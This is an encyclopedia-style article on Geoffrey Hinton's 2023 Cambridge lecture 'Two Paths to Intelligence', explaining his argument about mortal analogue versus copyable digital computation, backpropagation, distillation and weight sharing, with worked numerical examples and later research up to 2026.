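# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 Cambridge lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence"

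## The lecture, its occasion and the ideas it assumes

"Two Paths to Intelligence" is a public lecture that Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, gave at the University of Cambridge on 25 May 2023. He compared two kinds of machine that learn. The first is the digital computer, which can run any number of identical copies of one model. The second is hardware closer to a brain, where learned knowledge depends on the physical quirks of a single device and is lost when that device fails. Hinton concluded, contrary to what he had believed for most of his career, that the digital kind is probably the better learner and may soon surpass people.

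Three Cambridge bodies organised the lecture: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to the survival of humanity, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI and its consequences, and the university's Department of Engineering. The invitation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), advertised a talk on the risks of AI. Hinton's own abstract is mostly about hardware. It appears in full beside the recording, which came out on 5 June, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). The argument runs in five steps:

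1. Ordinary digital computers keep software separate from hardware. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it means that exactly the same computation can run on different machines.
2. A computer that learns what to do could give up that separation. It could run on low-power analogue hardware, which computes with continuous quantities such as voltages, and exploit the peculiarities of one device. For this it needs a learning method that works without a good model of those peculiarities.
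3. Knowledge gained in this way is "mortal", because it dies with the hardware. A younger machine can get it only by imitating the outputs of the older one, which is slow.
4. Digital copies of one model can each study different data and then share what they have learned. They can also use backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, which scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.
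5. Digital computation is therefore probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

The first four steps compare kinds of computer, and biology appears only in the conclusion. To reach it, Hinton must also assume that a brain resembles the mortal machine in the ways that matter and that evolution has not given brains a learning method as good as backpropagation. The last step also moves from acquiring knowledge to being intelligent, and the abstract contains no argument for that move.

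### Hinton and his departure from Google

Hinton arrived at King's College, Cambridge, in 1967. He started and abandoned several degrees, dropped out for a while to work as a carpenter, and then graduated in experimental psychology. He was unimpressed by what his teachers could tell him about the brain, and decided that the only way to understand a brain was to build one. In 1972 he began graduate work in AI at Edinburgh (Lambert, 2023, *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*). Most AI researchers at the time thought that intelligence was reasoning, and tried to write down its rules in symbols. Hinton preferred neural networks, programs made of many simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them.

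In 1986 Hinton published a paper on backpropagation in *Nature* with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Jon Cohen, a psychologist at Princeton, later told MIT Technology Review that "literally everything" in deep learning rests on the technique. But in the 1980s computers were slow and data scarce, and most of the field thought Hinton was wrong. That changed in 2012, when a network he built with two students far outperformed its rivals in ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest. Google bought their small company for $44 million. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

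Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and Lambert dates the resignation to 31 March. The public learned of it on 1 May from an interview in *The New York Times*. Two days later Hinton appeared by video link at EmTech Digital, a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*, so the Cambridge lecture was not his first major public appearance after leaving. The EmTech session was a half-hour interview, though, and the Cambridge lecture was an early chance to set out the argument at length.

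In the EmTech interview, which Coconote transcribed automatically as *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Hinton explained why he left. He was 75, his memory was getting worse, and he forgot to do things when he programmed. He had also changed his mind about how brains compare with computers, and a younger professor had urged him to speak out because people would listen to him. Hinton did not name the professor on stage, but Lambert identifies him as Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague to whom Hinton had written in February about the pace of AI progress.

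Hinton defended his employer, Google, when Lazarus interviewed him for *The Spectator* as the news broke. He thought the company had acted responsibly by holding its chatbots back for as long as it led the field. He did not disown his research either. He told the EmTech audience that he had conceded "maybe slight regrets" to the *Times* reporter, and that the newspaper had printed this as plain regrets. He was also keeping his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models.

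### The change of mind

For decades Hinton treated neural networks as rough models of the brain. He saw improving them as a way to find out what the brain was doing, and he assumed that the brain, after millions of years of evolution, was doing something better than they were. In 2015 he suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. In 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* reproduces the report, in which he recommends looking for an entirely different approach.

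By the spring of 2023 Hinton had changed his mind about whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. "I have suddenly switched my views", Fortune (2023) quotes him as telling *MIT Technology Review*. At EmTech he explained that the computer models probably work rather differently from brains, since they use backpropagation and the brain probably does not. That difference could favour either one, and Hinton stopped assuming that it favoured the brain.

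Much of Hinton's evidence was GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released in March. He reckoned that it had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, and that it knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. That would be 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. In conversation with Lambert he allowed that only some of the brain's connections may store knowledge, but at least ten trillion of them. Using ten trillion lowers the ratio to 10,000. These guesses favour GPT-4, because a tally of facts leaves out most of what a brain has to learn, such as how to walk or recognise a face, and because GPT-4 had far more text to learn from than anyone could read in a lifetime. Still, even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, GPT-4 would hold more knowledge per connection than a brain.

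GPT-4's reasoning also impressed Hinton. He gave it a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year, and asked what to do if he wanted every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. He put this at the level of a person with an IQ of 80 or 90, but such common-sense reasoning had been very difficult to achieve with the old rule-based programs. In a later interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he gave weight to the earlier ability of Google's unreleased chatbots to explain why a joke was funny, which had always been one of his tests of real understanding.

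LeCun was not persuaded, and wrote after Hinton had spoken in Cambridge: "Geoff only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". This is fair about the timing, and Hinton said much the same himself, but his worry was older. He had already told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. In 2023 he added the belief that the problem was close and an account of why digital machines might win.

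### The other talks

On Friday 26 May, the evening after the lecture, Hinton took part in a separate event at his old college, King's. King's E-Lab's *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI, Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) lists it as an interview followed by questions, in the Keynes Lecture Theatre. The best-known lines from his visit come from this event, not the lecture. Lambert reports that he said there "I decided to shout fire", suggested that humans might be "a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence", and admitted that he still could not take his own conclusion seriously at an emotional level.

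Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher who attended the Cambridge talks, published a technical critique of Hinton's argument on his blog on 30 May, within a week of the lecture.

Hinton went on giving versions of the lecture for years, and their titles are a poor guide to their contents. On 10 July 2023 he spoke to the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. He kept the Cambridge title, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), but promised a history of neural language models and a discussion of whether they understand what they are saying. In November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he reused much of the Cambridge abstract under a new title, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023). He made two significant changes to the wording. He now wrote that running the same model on different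 hardware "makes the model immortal", and he described the analogue path as an attempt to "mimic biology". The second change puts the link between analogue machines and brains near the start, whereas in May he had left it unstated until the conclusion.

Hinton kept the new title for Oxford's Romanes Lecture on 19 February 2024 and for a lecture in Bristol on 2 June 2025. By then he was opening with a tiny language model he had built in 1985, according to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

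### How a neural network learns

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection, and a network's weights store what it has learned.

At EmTech, Hinton used the example of a network that has to decide whether a picture shows a bird. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers. Neurons in the first layer might respond to edges. If one has a large positive weight for each pixel in a column and a large negative weight for each pixel in the next column, it becomes active only where the first column is bright and the second is dark. A second layer could combine edges, since two that meet at a sharp angle may be a beak, and a ring of them may be an eye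 or a fridge knob. A third layer could look for a beak and an eye in the right positions. Nobody could choose all these weights by hand, so the network starts with random ones and training improves them.

Two connections are enough to show how. Suppose an edge detector has activity *x* = 1. It feeds a "beak" neuron through the weight *w*₁ = 0.5, and the beak neuron feeds the "bird" output through the weight *w*₂ = 1.

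- Beak neuron: *h* = *w*₁ × *x* = 0.5
- Output: *y* = *w*₂ × *h* = 0.5

The picture does show a bird, so the output should have been 1. One common measure of the error is the square of the shortfall, (1 − *y*)², which here is 0.25. Training needs to know how this error would change if each weight went up slightly. The list of those rates of change, one for every weight, is the gradient. Backpropagation finds it by starting at the error and working back:

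- The error changes with the output at the rate −2 × (1 − *y*) = −1.
- For *w*₂, multiply by the activity that came through that connection: −1 × *h* = −0.5.
- For the beak neuron, multiply by the weight that carried its activity forward: −1 × *w*₂ = −1.
- For *w*₁, multiply that last result by the edge detector's activity: −1 × *x* = −1.

Both weights have negative rates, so raising either one reduces the error. Raising each by a tenth of the size of its rate brings *w*₁ to 0.6 and *w*₂ to 1.05. The output rises to 0.63, and the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. (Hinton imagined a much smaller step, from 0.5 to 0.501.) Repeating this over a great many pictures, with and without birds, turns the random weights into useful detectors.

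A language model learns in the same way from text. It outputs a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the right answer is the one that comes next in the text. If the training text reads "the capital of France is Paris", training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" a little more likely after the first five words. Hinton's early model did this with strings of symbols about family relationships. It represented each symbol by six numbers and learned from 112 examples. Hinton said at EmTech that many groups had discovered backpropagation, but his group showed that it could develop good internal representations. About ten years later, Bengio applied basically the same network to ordinary language and found that it worked, provided it was much bigger.

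Backpropagation matters in Hinton's argument because networks are large. A cruder way to find the gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see how the error changes. That is easy with two weights, but with a trillion it would take a trillion runs to make a single step. Backpropagation gets every rate of change from one forward pass and one backward pass. To work out what the beak neuron contributed, though, the backward pass above needed the exact value of *w*₂. A digital computer has that value in memory, but it may not be available in an analogue device, where the connection is a physical component with quirks that nobody has measured.

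## Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton calls a computation mortal if what it has learned is lost when the hardware fails. He calls digital computation immortal because its weights are numbers that another computer can load and use in exactly the same way. The knowledge therefore survives the failure of any one computer, as long as somebody has kept a copy of the weights.

### The price of exact copies

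Digital computers use extra energy to make this possible. A digital chip treats a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, so a transistor that runs slightly high or low still gives the right digit, and small errors disappear at each step. Two chips from different factories can therefore give the same result to the last digit. But keeping the two voltages well apart takes power, and a single multiplication takes many transistors. The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, point out that fetching data from memory outside the chip can use orders of magnitude more energy than the multiplication itself.

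An analogue circuit gets the multiplication from physics. The current through a component equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which measures how easily it lets current through. Currents that meet in a wire add up. So if voltages stand for the activities of neurons and conductances stand for weights, the current in the wire is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. With 0.2 and 0.5 volts across conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens:

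0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 microamps

A grid of such components does this for a whole layer at once, without moving the weights. Hinton used this kind of circuit as his example in Cambridge, according to an unsigned summary of the lecture, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Explores Two Paths to Intelligence*, which mentions a power budget of about 30 watts.

Suppose the settings are copied to a second chip, where a manufacturing flaw gives the second component a conductance of 4.4 when its setting is 4. The same voltages now produce 0.6 + 2.2 = 2.8 microamps, which is 8% too much. A large network would have billions of errors like this. The flawed chip could still have learned the job if it had been trained by itself. Training would have stopped at a setting of about 3.6, which behaves like 4 on this chip. That setting would be wrong for the first chip, because each chip's learned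 settings compensate for its own flaws.

Hinton thinks the same is true of people. In December 2022 he told Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake, that uploading a mind to a computer is "nonsense", because the strengths of a brain's connections are useless without the exact behaviour of its neurons, the delays between them and the chemicals in the local blood supply. He said that a network with a trillion weights that runs on a few watts may also have to be mortal, and that anyone who wanted a billion of them would have to train each one separately, like "a billion toddlers".

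Thinking about energy also led Hinton to change his mind. At a panel in October 2023, transcribed as MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, he recalled that he had been considering that spring how analogue computing could save energy when he realised that digital models might be better than brains. He suggested that digital intelligence needs too much energy to have evolved, so people had to build it. This would explain why evolution never produced the better design, but it isn't evidence that the digital design is better. Hinton bases that claim on how each kind of machine learns.

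### Learning on hardware that nobody has measured

A mortal machine has to be trained on its own hardware, where nobody knows the exact weights that backpropagation needs. If a computer calculates the backward pass from the chip's design, it will make an error at every connection, such as using a weight of 4 where the chip has 4.4. In a deep network, these errors compound from layer to layer. It is also hard to measure everything and correct the computer's model of the chip, and *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) treats exact gradients as generally unobtainable for a physical system.

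Hinton told Radical Ventures that backpropagation needs "a perfect model" of the forward pass, but that is too strong for easy tasks. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022), which Hinton co-wrote, reports a test of feedback alignment, an extreme case in which the backward pass uses random weights unrelated to those used in the forward pass. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified only 2.9% of the test images, against 2.4% with backpropagation. On ImageNet, where it had to choose among 1,000 categories, it misclassified 95%, against 37%.

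Perturbation methods make a small change to the network, run it again and measure how the error changes, so they don't need a backward pass. Activity perturbation changes the activity of a neuron. A neuron with inputs 1 and 2 might have an activity of 1 when it should be 2, giving a squared error of 1.

- Raise the activity by 0.1. The error falls to (2 − 1.1)² = 0.81.
- The error changed by −0.19, so the estimated slope is −0.19 ÷ 0.1 = −1.9. The true slope is −2, and a smaller nudge would come closer to it.
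- A weight affects the activity in proportion to its input. Multiplying by the inputs gives gradients of −1.9 for the first weight and −3.8 for the second.

Raising the weights by 0.19 and 0.38, a tenth of the size of their gradients, increases the activity from 1 to 1.95. This calculation didn't use the values of the weights or depend on what lay between the neuron and the error, which could have been ten more layers of components with unknown flaws.

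This method is hard to use with many neurons. Nudging them one at a time takes a separate run for each, so in practice they all get a random nudge at once, and the only measurement is the change in the error. Suppose two neurons have slopes *s*₁ and *s*₂ and get nudges *u*₁ and *u*₂ of the same size, each up or down at random. The error changes by about *s*₁*u*₁ + *s*₂*u*₂. Dividing by *u*₁ to estimate the first neuron's slope gives *s*₁ + *s*₂ if the nudges went the same way and *s*₁ − *s*₂ if they went opposite ways. Averaging over many runs gives the right slope, but any single run is off by *s*₂.

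With 101 neurons of similar slope, each estimate includes a hundred of these stray terms. Their random signs make them partly cancel, leaving noise that is typically √100 = 10 times as large as the slope. Averaging reduces this noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so it takes about 100 runs to make the noise as small as the slope, and nudging everything at once saves much less than it seems to.

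The same is true of nudging the weights directly, except that there are far more weights than activities. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has 1,000 activities and a million weights. Ren and colleagues proved that perturbing activities instead of weights divides the variance of the estimate, a measure of its noise, by the number of inputs per neuron, here 1,000. The variance still grows with the number of neurons.

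Their remedy was to give small parts of the network errors of their own, so that fewer nudges interfere with one another. They attached separate errors to blocks of layers, to patches of the image and to groups of neurons, about a quarter of a million in one of the larger networks. The share of test images that each method got wrong was:

| Task | Backpropagation | Activity perturbation, one overall error | Activity perturbation, local errors |
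|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.41% | 3.76% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 33.62% | 59.72% | 30.68% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 36.82% | 98.83% | 58.37% |

Activity perturbation did hardly better than guessing on ImageNet when it used a single overall error. Local errors made it much more accurate, but they also limited how well the network could learn. When Ren and colleagues kept the local errors and used backpropagation within each block, the network still got 54.37% of ImageNet wrong. Noise therefore explains only about 4 points of the 21.5-point gap. The rest comes from splitting up the goal, since layers that each reduce a separate error learn less well to work together. The results also slightly overstate how well the method would work on analogue hardware, because they come from digital computers and the last layer always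 used backpropagation.

### Which algorithm Hinton presented

The abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says the lecture will present "one such algorithm" for analogue hardware but doesn't name it. In his critique, Huszár says it is forward-forward, which Hinton had presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2022. But he also compares it to evolution strategies, which try random variations of a network and move towards those that score better.

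Forward-forward replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on artificial "negative" data. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the negative data, without comparing random variations. Hinton told Radical Ventures that the negative pass could happen offline, as it might in a sleeping brain, and that a brain watching the world can't keep stopping to run itself backwards.

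Activity perturbation fits Huszár's comparison much better. Ren and colleagues relate their family of methods to evolution strategies because both use a single score for the whole network to guide learning. So Hinton probably described activity perturbation in Cambridge, although the written accounts are inconclusive. His argument depends only on some such method existing and on backpropagation scaling better. The ImageNet results available when he spoke supported the second point.

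### Progress since the lecture

By 2026 a different method had come much closer to backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, is meant for systems that settle into a resting state on their own, as a circuit does when its voltages stop changing. The system first settles on an answer. A small push then moves its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. Each weight changes according to the local difference between the two resting states. The push spreads through the whole system, so every part receives its own error signal, whereas activity perturbation uses one number for all of them. As the push gets smaller, the weight changes approach those that backpropagation would compute.

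Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used equilibrium propagation to train a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet pictures. The network's first guess was wrong 33.81% of the time, against 32.35% for the same network trained with backpropagation. The right category was missing from its top five guesses for 13.23% of pictures, against 12.20%. Hinton's 2012 network had a top-five error of 15.3%. The gap of 1.5 points is much smaller than the 21.5 points of 2022, though the networks aren't the same.

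This work tested the algorithm on ordinary digital processors. Kerjan and colleagues used a kind of network that is convenient to simulate, but they say it is unclear whether anyone could build it efficiently in hardware. Physical demonstrations of equilibrium propagation and related methods are still very small. The researchers suspect that the remaining difficulty lies more in what physical systems can compute than in the learning method.

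Pandey and colleagues designed a circuit in which every connection is a transistor whose gate voltage serves as its weight. Each transistor adjusts itself by comparing its own voltages before and after a push at the output. The largest such circuit anyone had built contained 32 trainable transistors, but Pandey and colleagues simulated much larger ones using the detailed device models that chip designers use. A simulated circuit with 1,247 transistors classified 98.06% of small handwritten digits correctly, and 96.9% after training with mismatched transistors and noisy measurements. Simple linear classifiers reach about 96% on the same task. The largest simulated circuit, with 13,664 transistors, generated grammatical sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 words and word pieces.

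A circuit can learn despite its mismatched parts, as Hinton's account of mortal machines requires. But the two larger circuits connect inputs directly to outputs, with no hidden neurons. The hard part of training a deep network is working out how much each hidden neuron contributed to the error, so these two circuits provide little evidence about whether the method would keep working as layers are added.

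The result most directly relevant to Hinton's premise uses backpropagation itself. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) simulated chips that store weights as conductances in a grid. Signals sent through the grid one way carry out the forward multiplication, and error signals sent the other way carry out the multiplication for the backward pass, using the same physical components. If a conductance is actually 4.4, both passes use 4.4, so no one needs to know its value. The grid replaces the accurate model that Hinton thought backpropagation could get only from digital hardware.

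The design still uses a digital processor to compute how much each weight should change, because these sums need precision. In an example from Wu and colleagues, contributions of +10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, which rounding can erase. The processor accumulates small changes until they are large enough for the grid, then sends electrical pulses to adjust the conductances. The pulses are imprecise, but training can correct for moderate errors because the next forward and backward passes use the conductances that resulted.

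Wu and colleagues trained language models with up to 123 million weights, using device behaviour taken from laboratory measurements. Based on the trend across five model sizes, ten times as many weights would cut the prediction error by about 41%, compared with 42% for digital training. The analogue models were somewhat worse than the digital ones at every size. The largest was about 8,000 times smaller than GPT-4, which Hinton guessed had a trillion connections, and the trend may not hold at that scale.

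Algorithms for analogue hardware have therefore closed much of the gap, but the hardware itself has made little progress, and no physical analogue network is anywhere near the size of a digital language model. Hinton's claim that backpropagation scales better than any method "yet found" for analogue hardware was fair in 2023 and is still true of existing hardware, but the simulations make it seem much less likely to remain true.

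### Two objections

Huszár objected to this premise. He argued that researchers' failure to find a rival to backpropagation doesn't show that none exists, and that the brain may be using one nobody has discovered. The best reply is that people have looked hard for one. Hinton spent decades looking and hoped the brain's way of learning would prove better, so his failure to find it is some evidence that no rival exists. That evidence has been weaker since 2026, when one candidate came within a point or two of backpropagation on a task where its predecessors had failed badly.

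Still, a method that approximates the same gradient can at best match backpropagation. To learn better than backpropagation, the brain would need something else, and nothing in the recent results suggests what that might be. Hinton's second argument, based on copying, would hold even if analogue machines learned as well as digital ones.

The other objection is that computation need not be mortal to use little energy. A LessWrong user, the gears to ascension (2023), raised it in *Hinton* in February 2023, in response to an earlier talk. The user argued that large parallel chips use most of their energy moving data through wiring, so computing inside memory would save energy whether or not the knowledge is tied to one chip. One could also scan a trained chip, load an approximate copy onto another and train the copy to imitate the original.

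Hinton's best reply, which the same comment concedes, is that a network that has learned to exploit the flaws of its own hardware won't behave the same way on hardware with different flaws. Engineers can measure each component and correct it until it matches, but Wu and colleagues avoid doing this repeatedly during training because, they note, it takes extra time and energy. That is a weak argument against copying a finished model, since each chip needs to be corrected only once and may then run the model for years. How well such copies would work is an open question, because both 2026 hardware studies trained networks on imperfect devices but neither tested moving a trained network from one device to another.

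If the objection is right, Hinton was wrong to treat low-energy computing and copyable knowledge as alternatives, and future machines could have much of both. That would hardly reassure him, because brains would still be impossible to copy and digital intelligence would lose its one clear disadvantage, its high energy use.

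## How brains and digital models pass on what they learn

Even if analogue machines learned as well as digital ones, it would be harder for them to pass on what they know. Hinton said that brains can only use distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Digital models can also use weight sharing, in which identical copies of a network pool their proposed weight changes.

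### Distillation

Hinton worked on distillation at Google because the most accurate networks were often too expensive to run for millions of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on Rich Caruana's work and trained small networks to imitate large ones. They wanted the small network to learn from the probabilities that the large one gave to wrong answers. In their example, a network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, a difference that the ordinary label "BMW" leaves out.

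A network gives each category a score and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of category *i*, *q*ᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the categories. *T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the scores and makes the probabilities more even:

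| Category | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The BMW's 0.57, for example, is exp(5/4) = 3.49 divided by the total for the three categories, 3.49 + 1.65 + 1 = 6.14.

At temperature 1, the two wrong answers together get about 5% of the probability, so a small network would receive almost no penalty for ranking them in the wrong order. At temperature 4 they get 43%, so the same mistake brings a larger penalty. The small network trains at the same high temperature as its teacher and returns to temperature 1 afterwards.

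Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's answers at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against answering 3. They chose the size of that correction using the test results, which inflates the figure a little. The small network had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's answers about other digits, such as which 2s look a bit like 3s.

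Distillation can also combine what several networks have learned about the same task. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting weights. The networks' averaged predictions were correct for 61.1% of short stretches of sound, compared with 58.9% for one network alone. A single network trained to imitate the ten reached 60.8%. So machines that can't exchange weights can still pool knowledge, but this requires training a student network on a large set of examples.

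Hinton thinks people teach each other in much the same way. He said in dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) that when he produces sentences, the listener tries to change their synapses so that they might have said the same thing. But a listener gets much less information than the small network did, because a speaker picks one word at a time and doesn't reveal how likely the other words were.

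Language models learn from people under the same limitation. In Cambridge, Hinton called this kind of learning distillation too, according to *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Explores Two Paths to Intelligence*. The models compensate by reading a great deal of text. If nine writers in ten follow "fish and" with "chips", a model that reads enough of them will learn a probability of about 0.9. At EmTech, Hinton said that digital models had so far absorbed human writing "in a fairly slow way" and would learn much faster from direct experience of the world, according to Coconote's transcript.

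### Weight sharing

Suppose *N* copies of a model have the same weight *w*, and each studies different data and works out the change Δ*w* that it wants. They all adopt the average:

new *w* = *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) ÷ *N*

If two copies have a weight of 0.50, and one computes a change of +0.04 while the other computes a change of -0.02, the average change is +0.01. Both move to 0.51 and are identical again.

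Averaging the copies' weight changes can be exactly the same as training one machine on all the data. In the simplest kind of training, each copy's change is its gradient multiplied by a fixed step size, so averaging the changes is the same as averaging the gradients. The match is exact only if the copies start each step with the same weights, use equal amounts of data and average after every step. If they take many steps before averaging, they calculate gradients for different weights, and the match is only approximate. If they train separately for long enough, one copy may use a neuron to detect beaks while another uses the same neuron to detect wheels, and the averaged neuron may detect neither.

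Analogue devices with different flaws have this problem from the start. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Hinton wrote that their learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

Hinton had already described weight sharing in 2015, when he and his colleagues explained how Google had trained a network on 100 million labelled images. Many copies of the network worked on different batches and sent their gradients to a central server, which sent back new weights. Training still took about six months. Hinton treated weight sharing then as a way to finish a large job sooner, and first presented it in 2023 as something that brains can never do.

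Hinton also overstated how fully digital copies share what they learn. He said at EmTech that with 10,000 copies, "whenever one of them learns anything all the others know it", but averaging dilutes what each copy learns. If one copy computes an increase of 0.04 for a weight and the other 9,999 compute no change, every copy raises that weight by only 0.000004. Larger steps can offset some of this dilution, but steps that are too large make training unstable.

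Pooling works much better for patterns that recur across the data. Hinton's example at EmTech was a doctor who has seen 100 million patients instead of a thousand. If a disease affects one person in a million, the ordinary doctor will probably never see a case, while the other will have seen about a hundred cases and may notice what they have in common.

### How much can be shared at once

In May 2024, Hinton said that copies of a model could share information "with a bandwidth of trillions of bits". *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, Stellar Moments' notes on a talk he gave after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, gives a lower figure of a billion bits for an exchange between two models. That is ten million times the roughly 100 bits it gives for a sentence.

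For a model with a trillion weights, the ratio could be much higher. At 16 bits per weight, one full exchange transfers 16 trillion bits. Someone who heard a 100-bit sentence every five seconds for two billion seconds (about 63 years) would take in 40 billion bits, or 1/400 as much.

These figures measure the size of the message, not how much the other copies can learn from it. Suppose a copy has read one 100-bit sentence. The change to its weights depends only on that sentence and the old weights, which the other copies already have. So the 16 trillion bits it sends them contain at most 100 bits of new information. If 10,000 copies have each read a million different sentences of that length, they have up to a trillion bits to share. The advantage over people is still enormous, but it depends on how much the copies have read in total.

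### Better learning or more reading?

GPT-4 seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, though it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. At EmTech, Hinton took this as a sign that backpropagation may be "a much much better learning algorithm" than the brain's.

He had made almost the same comparison before he changed his mind about brains, when he thought each method was good at something different. In July 2021, in the conversation published as *Khipu 2021 Event Series in AI* (2021), he said that backpropagation could squeeze a huge amount of knowledge into a trillion connections. The brain, he said, had 100 trillion and didn't need to economise on them, but it could learn from much less data.

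He returned to this view in a later interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. He said the largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. People live for only about two billion seconds, or one second for every 50,000 connections in the brain. He therefore saw brains and models as "solving somewhat different problems".

GPT-4 may know more than a person simply because it has read more. Someone who reads for two hours a day for 60 years, at 250 words a minute, reads about 660 million words. A model that trains on a trillion words has read 1,500 times as much, and Hinton guessed that GPT-4 knew a thousand times as much as a person. By these figures, GPT-4 learned no more per word than a human reader does. The comparison is crude, since people learn from much more than books, and by its trillionth word a model is probably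 reading things it has read before. Still, GPT-4's knowledge shows that backpropagation can store a lot in a small space, but doesn't show that it learns more from the same experience.

Hinton can accept this and keep his conclusion, because weight sharing made so much reading practical. He made this argument in later abstracts, but more cautiously over time. In his November 2023 abstract, he wrote that sharing "is why" chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. By June 2025, in the abstract published by the University of Bristol, he called sharing "one reason".

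### How much each copy learns

Huszár's critique points to a weakness in this reply. Having many copies may not help much if each copy learns very little from each thing it encounters. His example was word order. Anyone who understands "and" knows that "apples and oranges" means the same as "oranges and apples". A network that learns by predicting the next word has to learn this from examples, and training on one order may do little to teach it the other.

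Hinton gave a good answer to this at the MIT panel in October 2023, though he wasn't replying to Huszár. According to the MIT CBMM transcript, he said that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing, so the undergraduate naturally needed far fewer examples. If they compare the undergraduate with a trained language model learning a new task, there is "not nearly so much difference". Both learn quickly because they already know a lot.

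However, this kind of learning happens in context. The model uses the instructions and examples it is given, and its weights stay the same, so there are no weight changes to average. *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023) describes this as "conditioning, not learning". Hinton's mechanism can therefore pool what models learn slowly in training, but not what they learn quickly in context. A copy can write down what it has worked out for other copies to read, but it is then sharing knowledge through sentences, as people do.

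With continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights while in use and could pool everything its copies learned. One obstacle is that training on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge, so developers usually have to mix in old material. Another is safety testing, because a model that changes every day could pick up new faults after a company has tested and released it.

As far as their makers have disclosed, the main chatbots still run on fixed weights in late 2026. Some keep notes about a user, but these are text the model reads later. Companies can also use conversations to train the next version, which spreads the lessons to every copy after a delay. Training fairly matches what Lambert wrote in 2023, that an AI can learn from its many separate interactions with the world and that when one part absorbs something new, every other part updates. Such updates don't happen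 while millions of people are talking to a chatbot.

### The forecast

Huszár reports that Hinton expected superhuman digital intelligence within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Hinton's 2015 estimate of 2070 or later now looks much too late. His 2016 forecast that AI would be much better than clinicians at reading medical images by 2021 was too early, and he admitted in 2024 that he had been wrong. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's predictions. Hinton, aged 78, still predicted in the spring of 2026 that AI would surpass human intelligence in his lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

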